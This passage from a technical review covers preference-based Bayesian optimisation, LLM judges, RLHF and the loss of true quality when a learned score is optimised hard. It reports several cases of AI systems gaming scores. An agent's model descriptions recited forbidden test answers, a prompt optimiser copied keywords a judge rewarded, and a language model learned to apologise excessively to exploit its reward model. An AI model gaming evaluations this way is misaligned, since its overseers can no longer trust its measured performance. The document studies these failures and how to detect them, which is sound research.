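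The search improved on existing models for both objectives. TabPFN, the most accurate of the 16 existing models, passed 17% of the tests that the agent had not seen during the search. One of the new models was almost as accurate and passed 71%. But some of the other new models did much worse on these tests than on the ones used in the search. The researchers found that these models' descriptions often recited the answers to the tests the agent had seen, which its instructions had explicitly forbidden.

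Here too, a model's description may not match how it makes predictions. The description of the 71% model gives a single slope for each feature, but the model predicts with a more precise function. The tests check many answers against the fitted model, so a badly misleading description would fail, but one that is wrong only in untested places would pass. Singh and colleagues also say it is unclear how well their score reflects what people can understand, so Lage and colleagues' question about human readers remains open for these models.

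#### Scoring the decision

A score can also measure the decision a person makes with the explanation. *Calibrating LLM Explanations to Human Decisions with Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trains a language model to write explanations that lead to good decisions. Taking action $a$ when the truth is $y$ has utility $U(a, y)$, and the training aims to maximise the average utility. Asking people about every draft would be too slow, so the researchers first collect real decisions and fit a model that predicts how people will respond to an explanation.

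This score addresses Poursabzi-Sangdeh's finding, because an explanation that overloads people and hides large mistakes would lead to worse decisions and so score lower. But it depends on the response model being right about explanations unlike those in its data, and an optimiser is likely to choose such explanations. The score also doesn't require an explanation to be faithful to the classifier. If the classifier is right about a tumour for a bad reason, an explanation that invents a good reason could lead the doctor to the correct decision and receive the highest score. The doctor would then have no warning that the same bad reason might produce a wrong answer for the next patient.

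## Learning which trade-off a person wants

A search for the Pareto front might end with classifiers A (97% accuracy, rating 5), B (95%, 7) and C (93%, 8) from the earlier example. Someone still has to pick one, and much of the search may have gone into options they would never choose. A short search also leaves gaps along the front. Ungredda and Branke (2021), in *One Step Preference Elicitation in Multi-Objective Bayesian Optimization*, point out that after only a few trials, the set found is unlikely to include the person's true favourite, even if every configuration in it is Pareto optimal.

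Stating the trade-off in advance would avoid this waste, but people often can't do it, as Lin, Astudillo and colleagues (2022) note in *Preference Exploration for Efficient Bayesian Optimization with Multiple Outcomes*. They can usually say which of two results they prefer, and software can infer the trade-off from these answers while the search is still running.

### Separating results from preferences

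In ordinary preferential Bayesian optimisation, a person compares two classifiers overall, and the surrogate model links the settings directly to the latent score. Lin and colleagues split this link in two and look for the configuration that solves

$$\max_x\; u(f(x))$$

Here $f(x)$ is the list of measured outcomes for configuration $x$, such as its accuracy and explanation rating, and $u$ turns those outcomes into the decision-maker's latent score. Each function has its own Gaussian process, fitted to experimental results for $f$ and, through the probit model, to comparisons for $u$.

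With this split, people compare results instead of settings. *Bayesian Optimization with Preference Exploration using a Monotonic Neural Network Ensemble* (Wang, Branke and Poloczek, 2025) gives the example of a customer who can compare two cars by speed and fuel consumption but not by their abstract design variables. The split also lets the software ask about outcomes it has only predicted, so a comparison doesn't need a new classifier. In the dog and cat task, $u$ has just two inputs, however many settings the experimenter tunes.

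The person who chooses the trade-off may not be the person who rated the explanations. A developer working from someone else's ratings, for example, would need to see examples of explanations rated 5 and 7, because the numbers alone mean little to anyone who didn't give them.

### One cycle of preference exploration

Lin and colleagues' method, Bayesian optimisation with preference exploration, alternates between sessions of questions, which involve no training, and batches of experiments.

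Suppose for simplicity that the decision-maker makes no mistakes and that their score is the rating plus $w$ times the accuracy in percentage points. At first, every $w$ from 0 to 2 is equally likely.

1. **A question about known results.** The decision-maker compares A with B and chooses B. Two rating points are therefore worth more than two percentage points, which rules out every $w$ above 1.
2. **A question about a predicted result.** The model of $f$ predicts that an untried configuration would reach 96% accuracy and a rating of 6.2. Compared with B, that is one percentage point more and 0.8 rating points less. The decision-maker still prefers B, which rules out every $w$ above 0.8.
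3. **An experiment.** Two more untried configurations are available. The model predicts 96.5% and 5.5 for G, and 94% and 7.6 for H. G would beat B only if $w$ were above 1, so its expected improvement is zero. H beats B if $w$ is below 0.6, and its expected improvement is 0.225 rating points. The experimenter trains H.
4. **An update.** H turns out to have 94.2% accuracy and a rating of 7.1. This changes the model's predictions for similar configurations, but the two earlier answers remain valid because they were about outcomes.

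Decision-makers sometimes pick the worse option. If this happens 10% of the time, the first answer lowers the probability that $w$ is above 1 from 50% to 10%, not to zero. A Gaussian process for $u$ doesn't assume a weighted sum. Each answer is less informative under this model, but it can represent someone who cares a lot about accuracy below 95% and very little above it.

The software chooses the question with the highest EUBO, the expected utility of the better option. It should avoid asking about results that no configuration can achieve, such as 99% accuracy with a rating of 10. Lin and colleagues therefore draw one plausible version of $f$ from the model and ask only about outcomes that this version can produce. They choose experiments by expected improvement, averaged over the uncertainty in both $f$ and $u$. *Multi-Objective Bayesian Optimization with Active Preference Learning* (2023)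 also averages over both.

Lin and colleagues tested the method only on simulated decision-makers, who picked the worse option 10% of the time. On the four main problems, which had between three and nine outcomes, each run alternated three sessions of 25 comparisons with batches of 8 or 16 experiments. The method found results with higher utility than a search for the whole front. It also beat a preferential search that modelled the latent score directly from the settings and could ask only about past results. Choosing questions from the full range of each outcome tended to work less well, because many combinations were unachievable.

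### Dominated recommendations

Ip and colleagues warn that a learned utility can lead to a dominated configuration. This can happen for two reasons. First, the model of $u$ may be wrong after only a few comparisons. An ordinary Gaussian process doesn't assume that higher accuracy is better, so it might predict a slightly lower utility for 96% accuracy than for 95% at the same rating. Second, even if the model of $u$ is correct, the search may stop at a configuration that scores well although a small change in its settings would raise both accuracy and the rating.

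Wang and colleagues address the faulty model of $u$ by replacing the Gaussian process with eight small neural networks whose weights are all positive, so that raising an outcome shouldn't lower the score. This holds only approximately, because the networks' activation function, Swish, dips slightly for negative inputs. Each answer then gives more information, because someone who chooses B over A must also prefer any result with at least 95% accuracy and a rating of at least 7 to any result with at most 97% accuracy and a rating of at most 5.

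On six simulated problems with 20 runs each, this method generally came closer to the best utility than the Gaussian process version, though a simple linear model did slightly better when the true utility was linear. The networks still beat the Gaussian process without the restriction on the weights, so the restriction explains only part of the gain. The restriction seems reasonable for accuracy and explanation ratings, but it would be wrong for some outcomes. Lin and colleagues mention a material that should be neither too stiff nor too flexible.

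#### Adding a local search towards the front

Ip and colleagues address the second cause with a method called PUB-MOBO. It asks a question and runs an experiment as Lin and colleagues do, then starts a local search from the configuration it has just tried. At each step, it looks for a direction that improves every objective. It finds the weights $\alpha_i$ that solve

$$\min_{\alpha_i \ge 0,\;\sum_i \alpha_i = 1}\; \Big\lVert \sum_i \alpha_i \nabla f_i(x) \Big\rVert^2$$

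where $\nabla f_i(x)$ is the slope of objective $i$ with respect to the settings. If the minimum is above zero, a small enough step along the weighted slope improves all the objectives.

Suppose there are two settings, and the slope of accuracy is $(1, 0)$ while the slope of the rating is $(0, 1)$. The best weights are a half each, and a step in the direction $(0.5, 0.5)$ raises both. If the slope of the rating were $(-1, 0)$, the weighted sum of the slopes would be zero. Any small change to the first setting that improved one objective would then worsen the other, and the local search would stop.

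The surrogate model estimates the slopes, and its estimates can be quite wrong even near configurations already tried. PUB-MOBO therefore measures the outcomes after each step. It also measures one extra configuration per step, chosen to reduce uncertainty about the slopes.

Ip and colleagues tested it on six problems with 20 runs each and a budget of 100 evaluations.

| Problem | Settings | Objectives |
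|---|---|---|
| DTLZ2 | 8 | 2 |
| DTLZ1 | 9 | 2 |
| DH1 | 10 | 2 |
| Vehicle safety | 5 | 3 |
| Marine design | 6 | 4 |
| Car side impact | 7 | 4 |

PUB-MOBO did best on all six problems, both in utility and in distance from the Pareto front. Local search helped little when it relied only on predicted slopes. Measuring the outcome after each step was enough to make it help on most of the three artificial test functions, but the three engineering problems also needed the extra measurements.

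The PUB-MOBO experiments used simulated users, whose answers came from a formula that always scored a dominating outcome higher. This is a sensible assumption, but it favours methods that move towards the Pareto front. Comparing methods by the number of questions also favours PUB-MOBO, because one of its cycles can include 21 evaluations for a single question, while the method without local search makes one evaluation per question.

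The extra evaluations would be a serious problem in the dog and cat task, where one local search can take as many training runs and marks as a participant's entire tuning run. Checking the final recommendation against the model of $f$ is a safeguard that needs fewer evaluations. If the model predicts that another configuration is better on both accuracy and the rating, the experimenter can train that one and compare.

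### Objectives known only through comparisons

Preference exploration requires a numerical measurement of every outcome. *Preferential Multi-Objective Bayesian Optimization*, by Astudillo and colleagues, allows every objective to be hidden. For each pair of options, the person says which is better on each objective separately. A rater might say that one explanation covers more of the animal and the other includes less of the background. The person isn't asked which quality matters more, so there is no $u$ to learn.

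| Approach | What the person compares | What the search returns |
|---|---|---|
| Preferential Bayesian optimisation | Two classifiers overall | One configuration |
| Preference exploration | Two combinations of measured outcomes | One configuration |
| Preferential multi-objective optimisation | Two classifiers, on each quality separately | A Pareto front |

The separate answers can come from different people. Astudillo and colleagues describe fitting an exoskeleton, where the wearer wants comfort and a technician wants low energy use. Asking them to agree on one overall answer each time could make the answers inconsistent. The researchers simulated this by giving inconsistent overall answers to a method with a single latent score. With 100 questions per run and 30 runs per problem, that method always found a worse front than their own. On one problem it did worse than random search, and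 it favoured designs that were extreme on one objective.

This is a good reason not to force a group into one answer if the aim is to see the whole trade-off. But the researchers measured success by hypervolume, which rewards covering the front, and a method with a single latent score isn't designed to do that. The tests don't show which method's results people would prefer.

### When to ask

Asking the decision-maker early can save more experiments, but predictions of what is possible are rougher at that stage. Ungredda and Branke ask only once, shortly before the search ends. The decision-maker picks a point on the continuous predicted front, and the search makes a final attempt to find something better. In their simulations, this gave significantly better results than having the decision-maker choose from the configurations found by the end of the search.

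Lin and colleagues tried asking for all 75 comparisons in one session, after a first batch of 16 or 32 experiments. This worked about as well as three sessions of 25 spread over the search, and it interrupts the decision-maker less. However, the decision-makers were simulated with fixed preferences, so the experiments didn't test whether later sessions help when people change their minds. The preferential search that could ask only about past results did better with several sessions, because its first session covered only the initial experiments.

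Wang and colleagues ask one question after each experiment and show only results that already exist. They argue that people who choose a predicted result may be disappointed to learn later that it is unattainable. The restriction made the Gaussian process version less effective. Telling people that some results are only predictions might reduce the disappointment without limiting the questions.

#### Letting the software decide

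In *QUIVER* (Burnat, 2026), the software chooses at every step between running an experiment and asking a question, according to which has the higher expected benefit per unit of cost. The question can be an ordinary comparison or an indifference adjustment, in which the decision-maker says how much one outcome would have to change to make two results equally good. For example, the decision-maker might say that 95% accuracy would need a rating of 6.2 to match A. Two percentage points are then worth 1.2 rating points, so $w$ is 0.6. A comparison would only have put $w$ above or below some value. Burnat cites an experiment with 83 roofing professionals in which adjustments took only about 15% more time and effort than comparisons.

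In the main tests, each experiment used 5 units of a 500-unit budget, each comparison 1 and each adjustment 1.15. The table shows the two harder problems. The shortfall is the gap to the best possible utility, given with its standard deviation over five runs. The numbers of experiments and questions are approximate.

| | Experiments only | Mostly comparisons | QUIVER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experiments | 100 | 20 | 92 |
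| Questions | 0 | 400 | 36 |
| Shortfall on WFG4 | 2.43 ± 0.12 | 2.24 ± 0.13 | 2.14 ± 0.15 |
| Shortfall on WFG9 | 3.77 ± 0.91 | 3.90 ± 1.5 | 2.82 ± 1.4 |

Burnat reports a 25% improvement on WFG9, but with five runs and so much variation, it could easily be due to chance. The clearest difference is on WFG4, where asking some questions worked better than asking none. On two easier problems, every method had almost no shortfall.

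The tests also provide only weak evidence that the software times its questions well. QUIVER asked an average of 36 questions on each of the four problems, easy or hard, and changed only the mix of comparisons and adjustments. In a separate test on one of the easy problems, it asked 159. When Burnat increased the penalty for each successive adjustment to imitate fatigue, the total fell to 70 and the average shortfall rose from 0 to 0.14. The simulated answers didn't become less accurate as fatigue grew, though Burnat notes that real answers might. All the simulated decision-makers had linear utilities.

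For the dog and cat task, deciding when to ask questions is fairly easy because comparing two pairs of numbers takes seconds, far less time than training and rating a new configuration. The experimenter could start with a handful of configurations spread over the allowed ranges, ask about five questions while the next classifier trains, and repeat one or two of those questions before the last few trials. If the decision-maker makes no mistakes and each question halves the remaining range of $w$, five answers narrow that range from 2 to about 0.06.

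Seeing a wide range of results first also helps people form a preference. *ParetoChat* (2026) assumes that people explore the entire range of outcomes before focusing on a promising region, and instructs its simulated decision-maker to do the same. Some people may find limits easier to think about than comparisons. In *Interactive Multi-Objective Probabilistic Preference Learning with Soft and Hard Bounds* (2025), the software shows several Pareto-optimal results, and the decision-maker then adjusts one limit. The limit can be a hard bound, such as a required accuracy of 93%, or a soft bound, such as a desired accuracy of 95%.

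### When to keep the whole front

*An Interactive Framework for Finding the Optimal Trade-off in Differential Privacy* (2025) agrees with Jiang and colleagues that exploring the whole front to pick one point is inefficient. In Jiang and colleagues' experiments, with 200 evaluations per run and 30 runs per problem, searching for one balanced result outperformed front-searching methods by a fairly small margin with three objectives and a much larger one with ten. On five-objective problems, the search's whole set of results sometimes had a larger hypervolume, even though the search wasn't designed to cover the front. Jiang and colleagues suggest that with so few evaluations, getting closer to the front can matter more than spreading along it.

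On their four-objective car design problem, however, aiming for one point gained almost nothing and lost more than a quarter of the coverage. The best single result had a hypervolume of about 0.36 with either approach. The whole set of results had a hypervolume of 0.74 when the search used expected hypervolume improvement (EHVI) to find the front, and 0.53 when it aimed for one point. None of their tests had only two objectives, but a two-objective front is just a curve, so covering it should take even fewer evaluations. Searching for the whole front is therefore probably practical when tuning for accuracy and one explanation rating.

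Jiang and colleagues accept that exploring the front can help people understand the problem and refine their preferences. Preferences can also change after the search. Suppose the decision-maker's early answers put $w$ below 0.5, so the search concentrates on configurations like C, and complaints about wrong predictions later raise $w$ to 1.5. The measurements of accuracy and ratings are still valid, and a new round of questions can update $u$ without any training. But the search will have tried few configurations like A, so the best one found may be poor, whereas a set that covers the front would already contain a good one.

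Another reason to keep it is that people in a group may want different trade-offs. Suppose a developer has a $w$ of 1.5 and a user has a $w$ of 0.3. The table shows how many rating points each classifier falls below each person's favourite.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | 0 | 1.0 | 3.0 |
| User | 1.8 | 0.4 | 0 |

Neither person ranks B first, but B may be the easiest for them to agree on. A search guided by only one of them could miss B, because it would concentrate on classifiers like A for the developer or C for the user. If the software pooled their answers in a single model of $u$, it would treat their disagreement about A and B as noise.

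In *Active Preference Learning over Latent Preference Archetypes for Many-Objective Bayesian Optimization*, Dubey, De Peuter and colleagues (2026) model the answers as coming from several distinct trade-offs, which may belong to different people or to one person in different situations. Their method infers how common each trade-off is. Some questions help to identify which trade-off applies, and others refine the weights within it. They report better results than methods with a single utility, both on artificial problems and on the design of a chemical process, all with at least four objectives.

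The method then recommends the configuration with the highest average score across the trade-offs. In the example, this is B if each person is weighted equally. B may be a fair compromise for a group that has to share one classifier. It suits one person less well if they want accuracy when sorting thousands of photos and clear explanations when teaching students to recognise breeds. That person would do better to keep both A and C and switch between them.

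## Automated judges and mixed sources of evidence

Human raters' limited time and patience constrain every search described so far. An automated judge, a model or metric that scores outputs in place of a human rater, removes most of this limit. *LLM-as-Judge on a Budget* (2026) prices a human judgement at $5, so a round of 10,000 judgements costs $50,000. A language model can score the same list without tiring, and the experimenter can rerun it on old outputs with the same instructions. Its scores still vary between identical queries and each query costs money, but averaging several scores is practical.

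### Errors that repetition leaves in place

A simple model splits the judge's score for configuration $x$ into three parts:

$$s(x) = f(x) + b(x) + \varepsilon$$

Here $f(x)$ is the average score that people would give, $b(x)$ is the judge's systematic error and $\varepsilon$ is its random error. Averaging $n$ queries divides the standard deviation of $\varepsilon$ by $\sqrt{n}$ but leaves $b(x)$ unchanged. Wahi (2026) points out in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* that a constant error is harmless, because the outputs keep their order. An error is dangerous when it varies with something the search can change.

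Suppose an experimenter tunes the length of a summary between 100 and 500 words. People give a 100-word summary a 7 and take off half a point for every further 100 words. The judge's scores match theirs except for an added bonus of one point per 100 words.

| Length in words | 100 | 200 | 300 | 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People's score | 7 | 6.5 | 6 | 5 |
| Length bonus | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| Judge's score | 8 | 8.5 | 9 | 10 |

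The search settles on 500 words, which raises the judge's score by two points and lowers the people's score by two. If each query has a random error of one point, the judge scores the 100-word version above the 500-word one about 8% of the time with a single query per summary. With 25 queries per summary this almost never happens, so the extra queries make the search choose the wrong length more consistently. A length bonus below half a point per 100 words would have done no harm, because people's dislike of length would have outweighed it.

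Testing the judge beforehand might not have revealed the problem. If people prefer longer summaries only up to 100 words, they and the judge would rank every pair the same way in a test that used only summaries under 100 words.

Real judges have errors of this kind. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a scoring model that had learned to give high marks to apologies, and the language model trained against it kept apologising until the training collapsed. In *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026), people chose the reasoning model's story in 55.2% of pairs, while an automated judge chose it in 98.3%. The judge's scores also showed almost none of the variation between individual readers, so it would be a poor substitute for a rater in personalised tuning.

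### Tuning prompts through a judge

The instructions given to a language model strongly affect its answers, but no formula links the wording to the quality of the answers. *Bayesian Optimization from Human Feedback* names prompt tuning as an application of learning from people's comparisons. In *LLM Prompt Duel Optimizer*, Wu, Verma and colleagues (2025) have a language model make the comparisons instead.

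Their method treats each prompt as a separate option, so it needs no kernel to measure how similar two prompts are. For every pair, the software counts wins and losses and derives a distribution for the probability that one beats the other, with mean $(w+1)/(w+l+2)$ after $w$ wins and $l$ losses. Thompson sampling then picks a prompt that plausibly beats the most others, and a rival that might still beat it. A language model answers the same questions under both prompts, and the judge chooses between the answers. From time to time, the software adds reworded versions of the leading prompt to the pool.

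Among methods that had no answer key, this method had the highest accuracy on 13 of 16 reasoning tasks, with ten runs per task. On a task about tracking seven shuffled objects, it reached 64.1%, against 54.3% for the next best method. On the "Geometric" task, it reached 59.8%, while a simpler method reached 65.0%.

The judge's errors were probably the cause. When two prompts led to different answers on that task, the judge picked the right one only 59% of the time. Wu and colleagues ran the search on a fixed pool of 20 prompts. With a perfect judge, the search found the best prompt by the fourth round, but with the real judge, the prompt it chose stayed at about sixth to eighth place.

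This plateau doesn't prove that the judge's errors were systematic. Suppose only prompt A is right on 15% of questions and only prompt B is right on 10%. A judge that is right 59% of the time, with purely random errors, would choose A in 51.8% of the duels where one answer is right and the other wrong, and it would take about 3,000 such duels to establish that lead. A judge that is right 87% of the time, as Claude 4.5 Sonnet was on this task, would need about 175. A better judge helps whether the errors are random or systematic, and the method overtook its rival with Claude as judge.

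Using one model both to guide a search and to grade its result risks circularity. Llama 3.3 did both on open-ended questions, scoring the new method's prompts 4.68 out of 5 and the rival's 4.50. Wu and colleagues therefore had four other models rescore the answers to one group of questions, and all four still scored the new method higher, by 0.09 to 0.20 points. Ten people also made blind comparisons on 20 examples, and on average 87% of them agreed with Llama's choice. These results are reassuring, although the sample is small and different language models may share a bias.

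Wahi describes a production system in which the optimisation did exploit the judge. One edit to a prompt copied keywords that the judge rewarded, which raised the share of explanations it passed from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the system became no more precise at identifying defects. According to *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026), nothing had directed the optimiser towards those keywords, but copying them was an easier way to raise the score than finding defects precisely. Even after six rounds of adjustments to the judge, it matched the expert labels on only 52% of 54 code repositories.

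Exploits of a flawed score are easier to spot in prompts than in numerical settings. Biddulph and Carroll (2026), in *Prompt Optimization Makes Reward Hacking Legible*, optimised prompts against scores with known loopholes and found that the resulting prompts described the exploits in readable language. Deleting those lines improved the model's behaviour and kept the legitimate gains. For numerical settings, a value stuck at the edge of its range, like the 500 words above, is a reason to look at the outputs.

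### Turning written feedback into comparisons

A language model can also interpret a person's opinion instead of replacing it. Suppose a decision-maker writes, "Below 94% accuracy a classifier is useless to me, and above that I only care about the explanations." The four classifiers in the earlier example were A (97%, rating 5), B (95%, 7), C (93%, 8) and D (94%, 6). Under the decision-maker's rule, their order is B, D, A, C, which settles all six comparisons. The rule also applies to classifiers that nobody has trained yet.

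*LILO* (Kobalczyk, Lin and colleagues, 2025) builds a search around written feedback. After each batch of experiments, a language model asks the decision-maker two questions. It then uses all the answers so far to label which result the person would prefer in each of up to 64 pairs. A Gaussian process with the probit model learns latent scores from these labels, and a noisy version of expected improvement selects the next batch. The language model only converts answers into preference labels, leaving uncertainty and exploration to the surrogate model.

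The researchers tested the method 32 times in each of ten simulated environments, including car design, indoor comfort and the choice of a neural network's architecture. Each run had eight batches, and each batch had as many configurations as there were settings to tune. The method improved faster than preferential Bayesian optimisation with two error-free comparisons per batch and ordinary Bayesian optimisation with two exact utility values per batch, though its lead shrank in later batches. Early in the search, one message per batch could be more useful than 8 to 16 comparisons. When the language model proposed the configurations itself, the search sometimes started well but improved little afterwards.

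The same team also tuned a language model's settings for writing news summaries, such as the maximum length and the temperature, which controls how random the wording is. Here the language model compared the summaries themselves, using the written feedback. The search did as well as the strongest conventional methods did when those methods had the most feedback.

Comparisons also worked better than numbers as the language model's output. The search made less progress when Kobalczyk and colleagues asked the model for a utility between 0 and 1. Wu and colleagues found better prompts in seven of eight tests when they used comparisons instead of scores from 1 to 5.

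In these experiments, a language model simulated the decision-makers after reading a description of the exact utility function. In the main tests, the same model, Llama 3.3, also interpreted the answers. Real people often can't describe their trade-offs so clearly, and writing a message takes longer than clicking on one of two options. The figure of 8 to 16 comparisons is therefore probably an upper limit on the value of a typical message.

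### The link to reinforcement learning from human feedback

Developers commonly use reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) to adapt language models to people's preferences. People compare pairs of outputs, a neural network called a reward model learns to predict their choices, and further training adjusts the language model to produce outputs that the reward model scores highly. The reward model usually follows the logistic model of choice, so RLHF infers a latent score from comparisons in much the same way as preference-based Bayesian optimisation. The two methods differ mainly in scale and in how they use the score.

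| | Preferential Bayesian optimisation | RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| What the method adjusts | A few settings | Millions or billions of network weights |
| Typical data | Tens of comparisons | Thousands to hundreds of thousands |
| Model of preferences | Gaussian process over settings | Neural network that reads outputs |
| Choice of questions | An acquisition function | Usually random pairs of current outputs |
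| Evidence on new outputs | Another answer from the rater | Usually the learned score |

The last row matters most for errors. In a preferential search, the rater sees nearly every configuration that is a serious candidate, whereas in RLHF the language model can train for thousands of steps on scores for outputs that no person has judged.

In *Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference*, Cercola, Capretti and Formentin (2025) use an acquisition function to choose which outputs to compare in RLHF. This requires an estimate of the reward model's uncertainty. Calculating it over all the model's weights is infeasible, so they apply the Laplace approximation only to the final layer, which has about 512 weights. Their method then pairs a promising output with a rival that is either strong or hard to predict.

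With 1,400 comparisons from a dataset of about 112,000, Cercola and colleagues' best version predicted 59.7% of unseen choices correctly, against 56.1% for standard RLHF. These are averages of three runs, with standard deviations of 1.4 and 2.2 percentage points. With 3,500 comparisons the figures were 63.5% and 54.9%, from a single run. Guessing would score 50%, so even the better reward models had learned little, which shows that a network needs many answers. Another reward model stood in for the human annotators, and the researchers didn't test whether the resulting language model was better.

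They also compared their method with a Gaussian process on a standard test function. With ten settings, the Gaussian process ran out of memory after 650 comparisons. With two settings, it completed only about 850 comparisons in ten hours. Neither limit matters to someone tuning three settings with 20 or 50 questions, and so few answers would give a neural network very little to learn from.

### Combining several sources

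An experimenter can fit a joint surrogate model to both a score that is easy to collect and human opinions that are harder to collect, but has to assume something about how the two are related.

#### A numerical score and human preferences

In *Efficient Controller Learning from Human Preferences and Numerical Data*, Theiner, Pfefferkorn and colleagues (2026) tune five settings of a self-driving car's trajectory planner. They use numerical scores from a simulation, which measure how closely a trajectory resembles ordinary human driving, and a passenger's choices between pairs of rides. They compare two ways of linking these sources.

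The first treats the sources as two correlated Gaussian processes and estimates their correlation $\rho$ from the data. A prior favours values near 1, so that the simulation has an influence before the passenger has answered anything. The second adds a correction to the numerical model:

$$g_{\text{passenger}}(x) = g_{\text{simulation}}(x) + \delta(x)$$

Here $\delta$ is a Gaussian process learned from the passenger's choices. This assumes that the simulation is roughly right and that its errors vary smoothly.

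Both versions started with 100 simulated evaluations. Preferential Bayesian optimisation on its own needed 10 to 15 comparisons, or 20 to 30 rides, to match what the two versions had achieved before their first comparison. The version with the correction was more consistent over the five trials, probably because $\rho$ is hard to estimate from so few answers.

The passenger was also simulated, using data from one human driver, and the numerical score came from a range of drivers, so the two sources were bound to be similar. If a passenger wanted the opposite of ordinary driving, the correction would first have to cancel the simulation's influence, and the early comparisons might be worse than with no simulation. A prior that favours a high correlation carries the same risk.

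#### An expert's opinion about a measurable objective

*Elicitation-Augmented Bayesian Optimization* (Haltia, Hyvönen and Kaski, 2026) deals with objectives that can be measured directly and uses an expert's comparisons as extra evidence. For example, a developer could say in seconds which of two learning rates will probably give the more accurate classifier, instead of spending ten minutes on training. Measurements and comparisons both update one Gaussian process. At each step, the software chooses the measurement or comparison with the highest expected benefit per unit of cost, much as QUIVER does.

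In the simulations, a measurement cost 5 units, a comparison cost 1 and the budget was 150. On a test function with six settings, comparisons took up 95% of the spending in the first quarter of the budget and 4% in the last. Comparisons find a good region quickly, but choosing precisely within it requires measurements. When comparisons cost twice as much as measurements, the software used no comparisons. When comparisons were very noisy, their share of spending in the first quarter fell to 31%.

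The model assumes that the expert ranks options by the true objective, with only random errors. Haltia and colleagues acknowledge that an expert may misunderstand the objective, and that their model treats the resulting errors as noise. If the developer always overrates high learning rates, the developer's repeated answers agree, so the model becomes more confident in the mistake. Measurements can correct it later, but only after some of the budget has been spent on the wrong region.

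*Enhanced Bayesian Optimization via Preferential Modeling of Abstract Properties* (A V, Shilton and colleagues, 2024) describes a method that uses expert advice but can ignore it when it is misleading. Experts compare designs on qualities that nobody can measure, such as how well the first plate of a spacecraft shield shatters debris. The predicted qualities become extra inputs to the surrogate model, which learns from measurements how much they matter. A second model uses only the original settings. At each step, the search uses whichever model makes the observed data more probable. With only a handful of measurements, though, this choice may be unreliable.

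#### A cheap judge with occasional human ratings

The same kind of correction applies to an automated judge. In the summary example, the judge's score exceeds the human score by 1 at 100 words. If people also rate a 300-word summary and the excess there is 3, a straight line through the two points predicts an excess of 5 at 500 words. The corrected score is then 5, and the shorter summary wins. If people have rated only 100-word summaries, a model with a constant error subtracts 1 everywhere, and the 500-word summary still wins with 9. The accuracy of the correction therefore depends on the human ratings near the configurations that the search favours.

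The rule for requesting a human rating therefore matters as much as the correction. *LABO* (2026) uses a language model's predictions as a cheap source of evidence alongside real experiments, and uses its surrogate model's uncertainty to choose which of the two evaluates a candidate. *LLM-Assisted Multi-Fidelity Bayesian Optimization* (2026) compares several methods that use language models in Bayesian optimisation, and finds that, of these, only LABO corrects the language model's output by explicitly modelling how it differs from real observations.

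*Beyond Static Bias* (2026) allows for a judge whose mismatch with the truth shrinks as it is queried more. Its method sets an upper limit on the remaining mismatch and switches to verified answers when further cheap queries to the judge no longer help enough. Setting the limit too low makes the search rely on the judge for too long, while setting it too high leads to unnecessary checks.

### What strong optimisation does to a learned score

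An automated judge makes it practical to test thousands of configurations instead of stopping after 20. If its scores are noisy, picking the highest-scoring configuration favours those whose scores are too high by chance. If the judge also makes systematic errors, the search favours configurations whose outputs it consistently overrates.

Bakshi and Bose (2026), in *Goodhart in the Planner*, derive how bad this can get. Suppose the judge's errors across the candidates have a standard deviation of $\sigma$, and nothing else is known about them. Picking the top-scoring one of $N$ candidates then guarantees a true gain over the average candidate of only

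$$\text{apparent gain} - \sigma\sqrt{N-1}$$

The figures here are in standard deviations of the judge's scores, with $\sigma = 0.3$. If the scores are normally distributed, the top score among 16 candidates is about 1.8 above the average, and the guaranteed gain is 0.6. With 256 candidates, the apparent gain rises to 2.8 but the guaranteed gain falls to −2.0. These guarantees assume the worst case, in which the whole error falls on the winner, and typical results are better. Spreading the choice over several high-scoring candidates gives a better guarantee. If the errors vary as much as the scores themselves, no selection method can guarantee a gain.

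Bakshi and Bose measured how a harder search affected the true return on simulated robots. A network learned a score from people's choices between video clips, and a planner searched for actions that scored well, starting from a policy copied from earlier data. On a running robot with crowd-sourced labels, a harder search reduced the true return from 480 to 262. When the planner used a perfectly accurate score instead of the learned one, a harder search raised the return from 884 to 980.

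The result was more extreme for a robot arm opening a drawer. One author had labelled 300 pairs, and 97.6% of the definite choices matched the true ranking. The copied policy opened the drawer in all ten runs, but when the search against the learned score was more than fairly gentle, the drawer stayed shut in all 20 runs. Across the experiments, harder search cut the true return by up to 76%, although the learned scores still predicted between 75% and 97% of held-out labels correctly. With 2,000 synthetic labels, search improved performance on the drawer task but still caused large losses on another.

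Average agreement with people is a poor guide to whether a judge is safe to optimise. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026) reports a judge whose scores had a correlation of 0.47 with the reference scores. Picking the answer it scored highest from several achieved only 21% of the possible improvement. In another test, the correlation was 0.70 and the improvement just 2.2%. A judge can raise its overall correlation by telling easy questions from hard ones, yet still be bad at choosing between answers to the same question.

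#### Forecasting the gain

Choi, Nam and Lee (2026), in *Predicting Human-Gain Curves under Local Proxy Optimization from Repeated Ratings*, estimate in advance how much people will benefit from optimising a judge's score. At least two people rate each item in a sample. If $d$ measures how far selection shifts the mix of items away from the original mix (the Kullback–Leibler divergence), the gain in the human score is approximately

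$$A\sqrt{d} + B\,d$$

$A$ reflects how well the judge's score tracks the human score overall. $B$ is negative when the items the judge scores highest are worse than that trend suggests. With $A = 1$ and $B = -1.5$, raising $d$ tenfold from 0.01 to 0.10 only doubles the gain, from about 0.085 to 0.17. Without the $B$ term, the predicted gain at $d = 0.10$ would be 0.32.

The forecasts were more accurate than ones that used only $A$, including in a test with GPT-4o as the judge. But Choi and colleagues checked them only up to $d = 0.10$. According to a formula Wahi cites, picking the better of two outputs can reach a $d$ of about 0.19, and picking the best of 1,000 can reach 5.9. The method can therefore show that a judge is failing under gentle selection, but not that a long search is safe.

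#### When fresh human checks work

A human check has to cover the outputs the search now favours. Further ratings of the 100-word summaries in the example would reveal nothing. If people rate the 100-word and 500-word versions four times each, with an error of one point per rating, the difference between the averages has a standard error of 0.7 points. That is precise enough to detect a two-point drop in human ratings when the judge's score rises by two.

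Bakshi and Bose found that labelling the planner's own trajectories helped more than any other remedy. They also used 100 ranked pairs of the planner's proposals to estimate the spread of the errors and limit the strength of the search. This was the safest fix they tested and kept 86% to 94% of the copied policy's return on two tasks, but it was too cautious where a stronger search would have helped. The pairs were ranked by true return, so human rankings would probably work less well.

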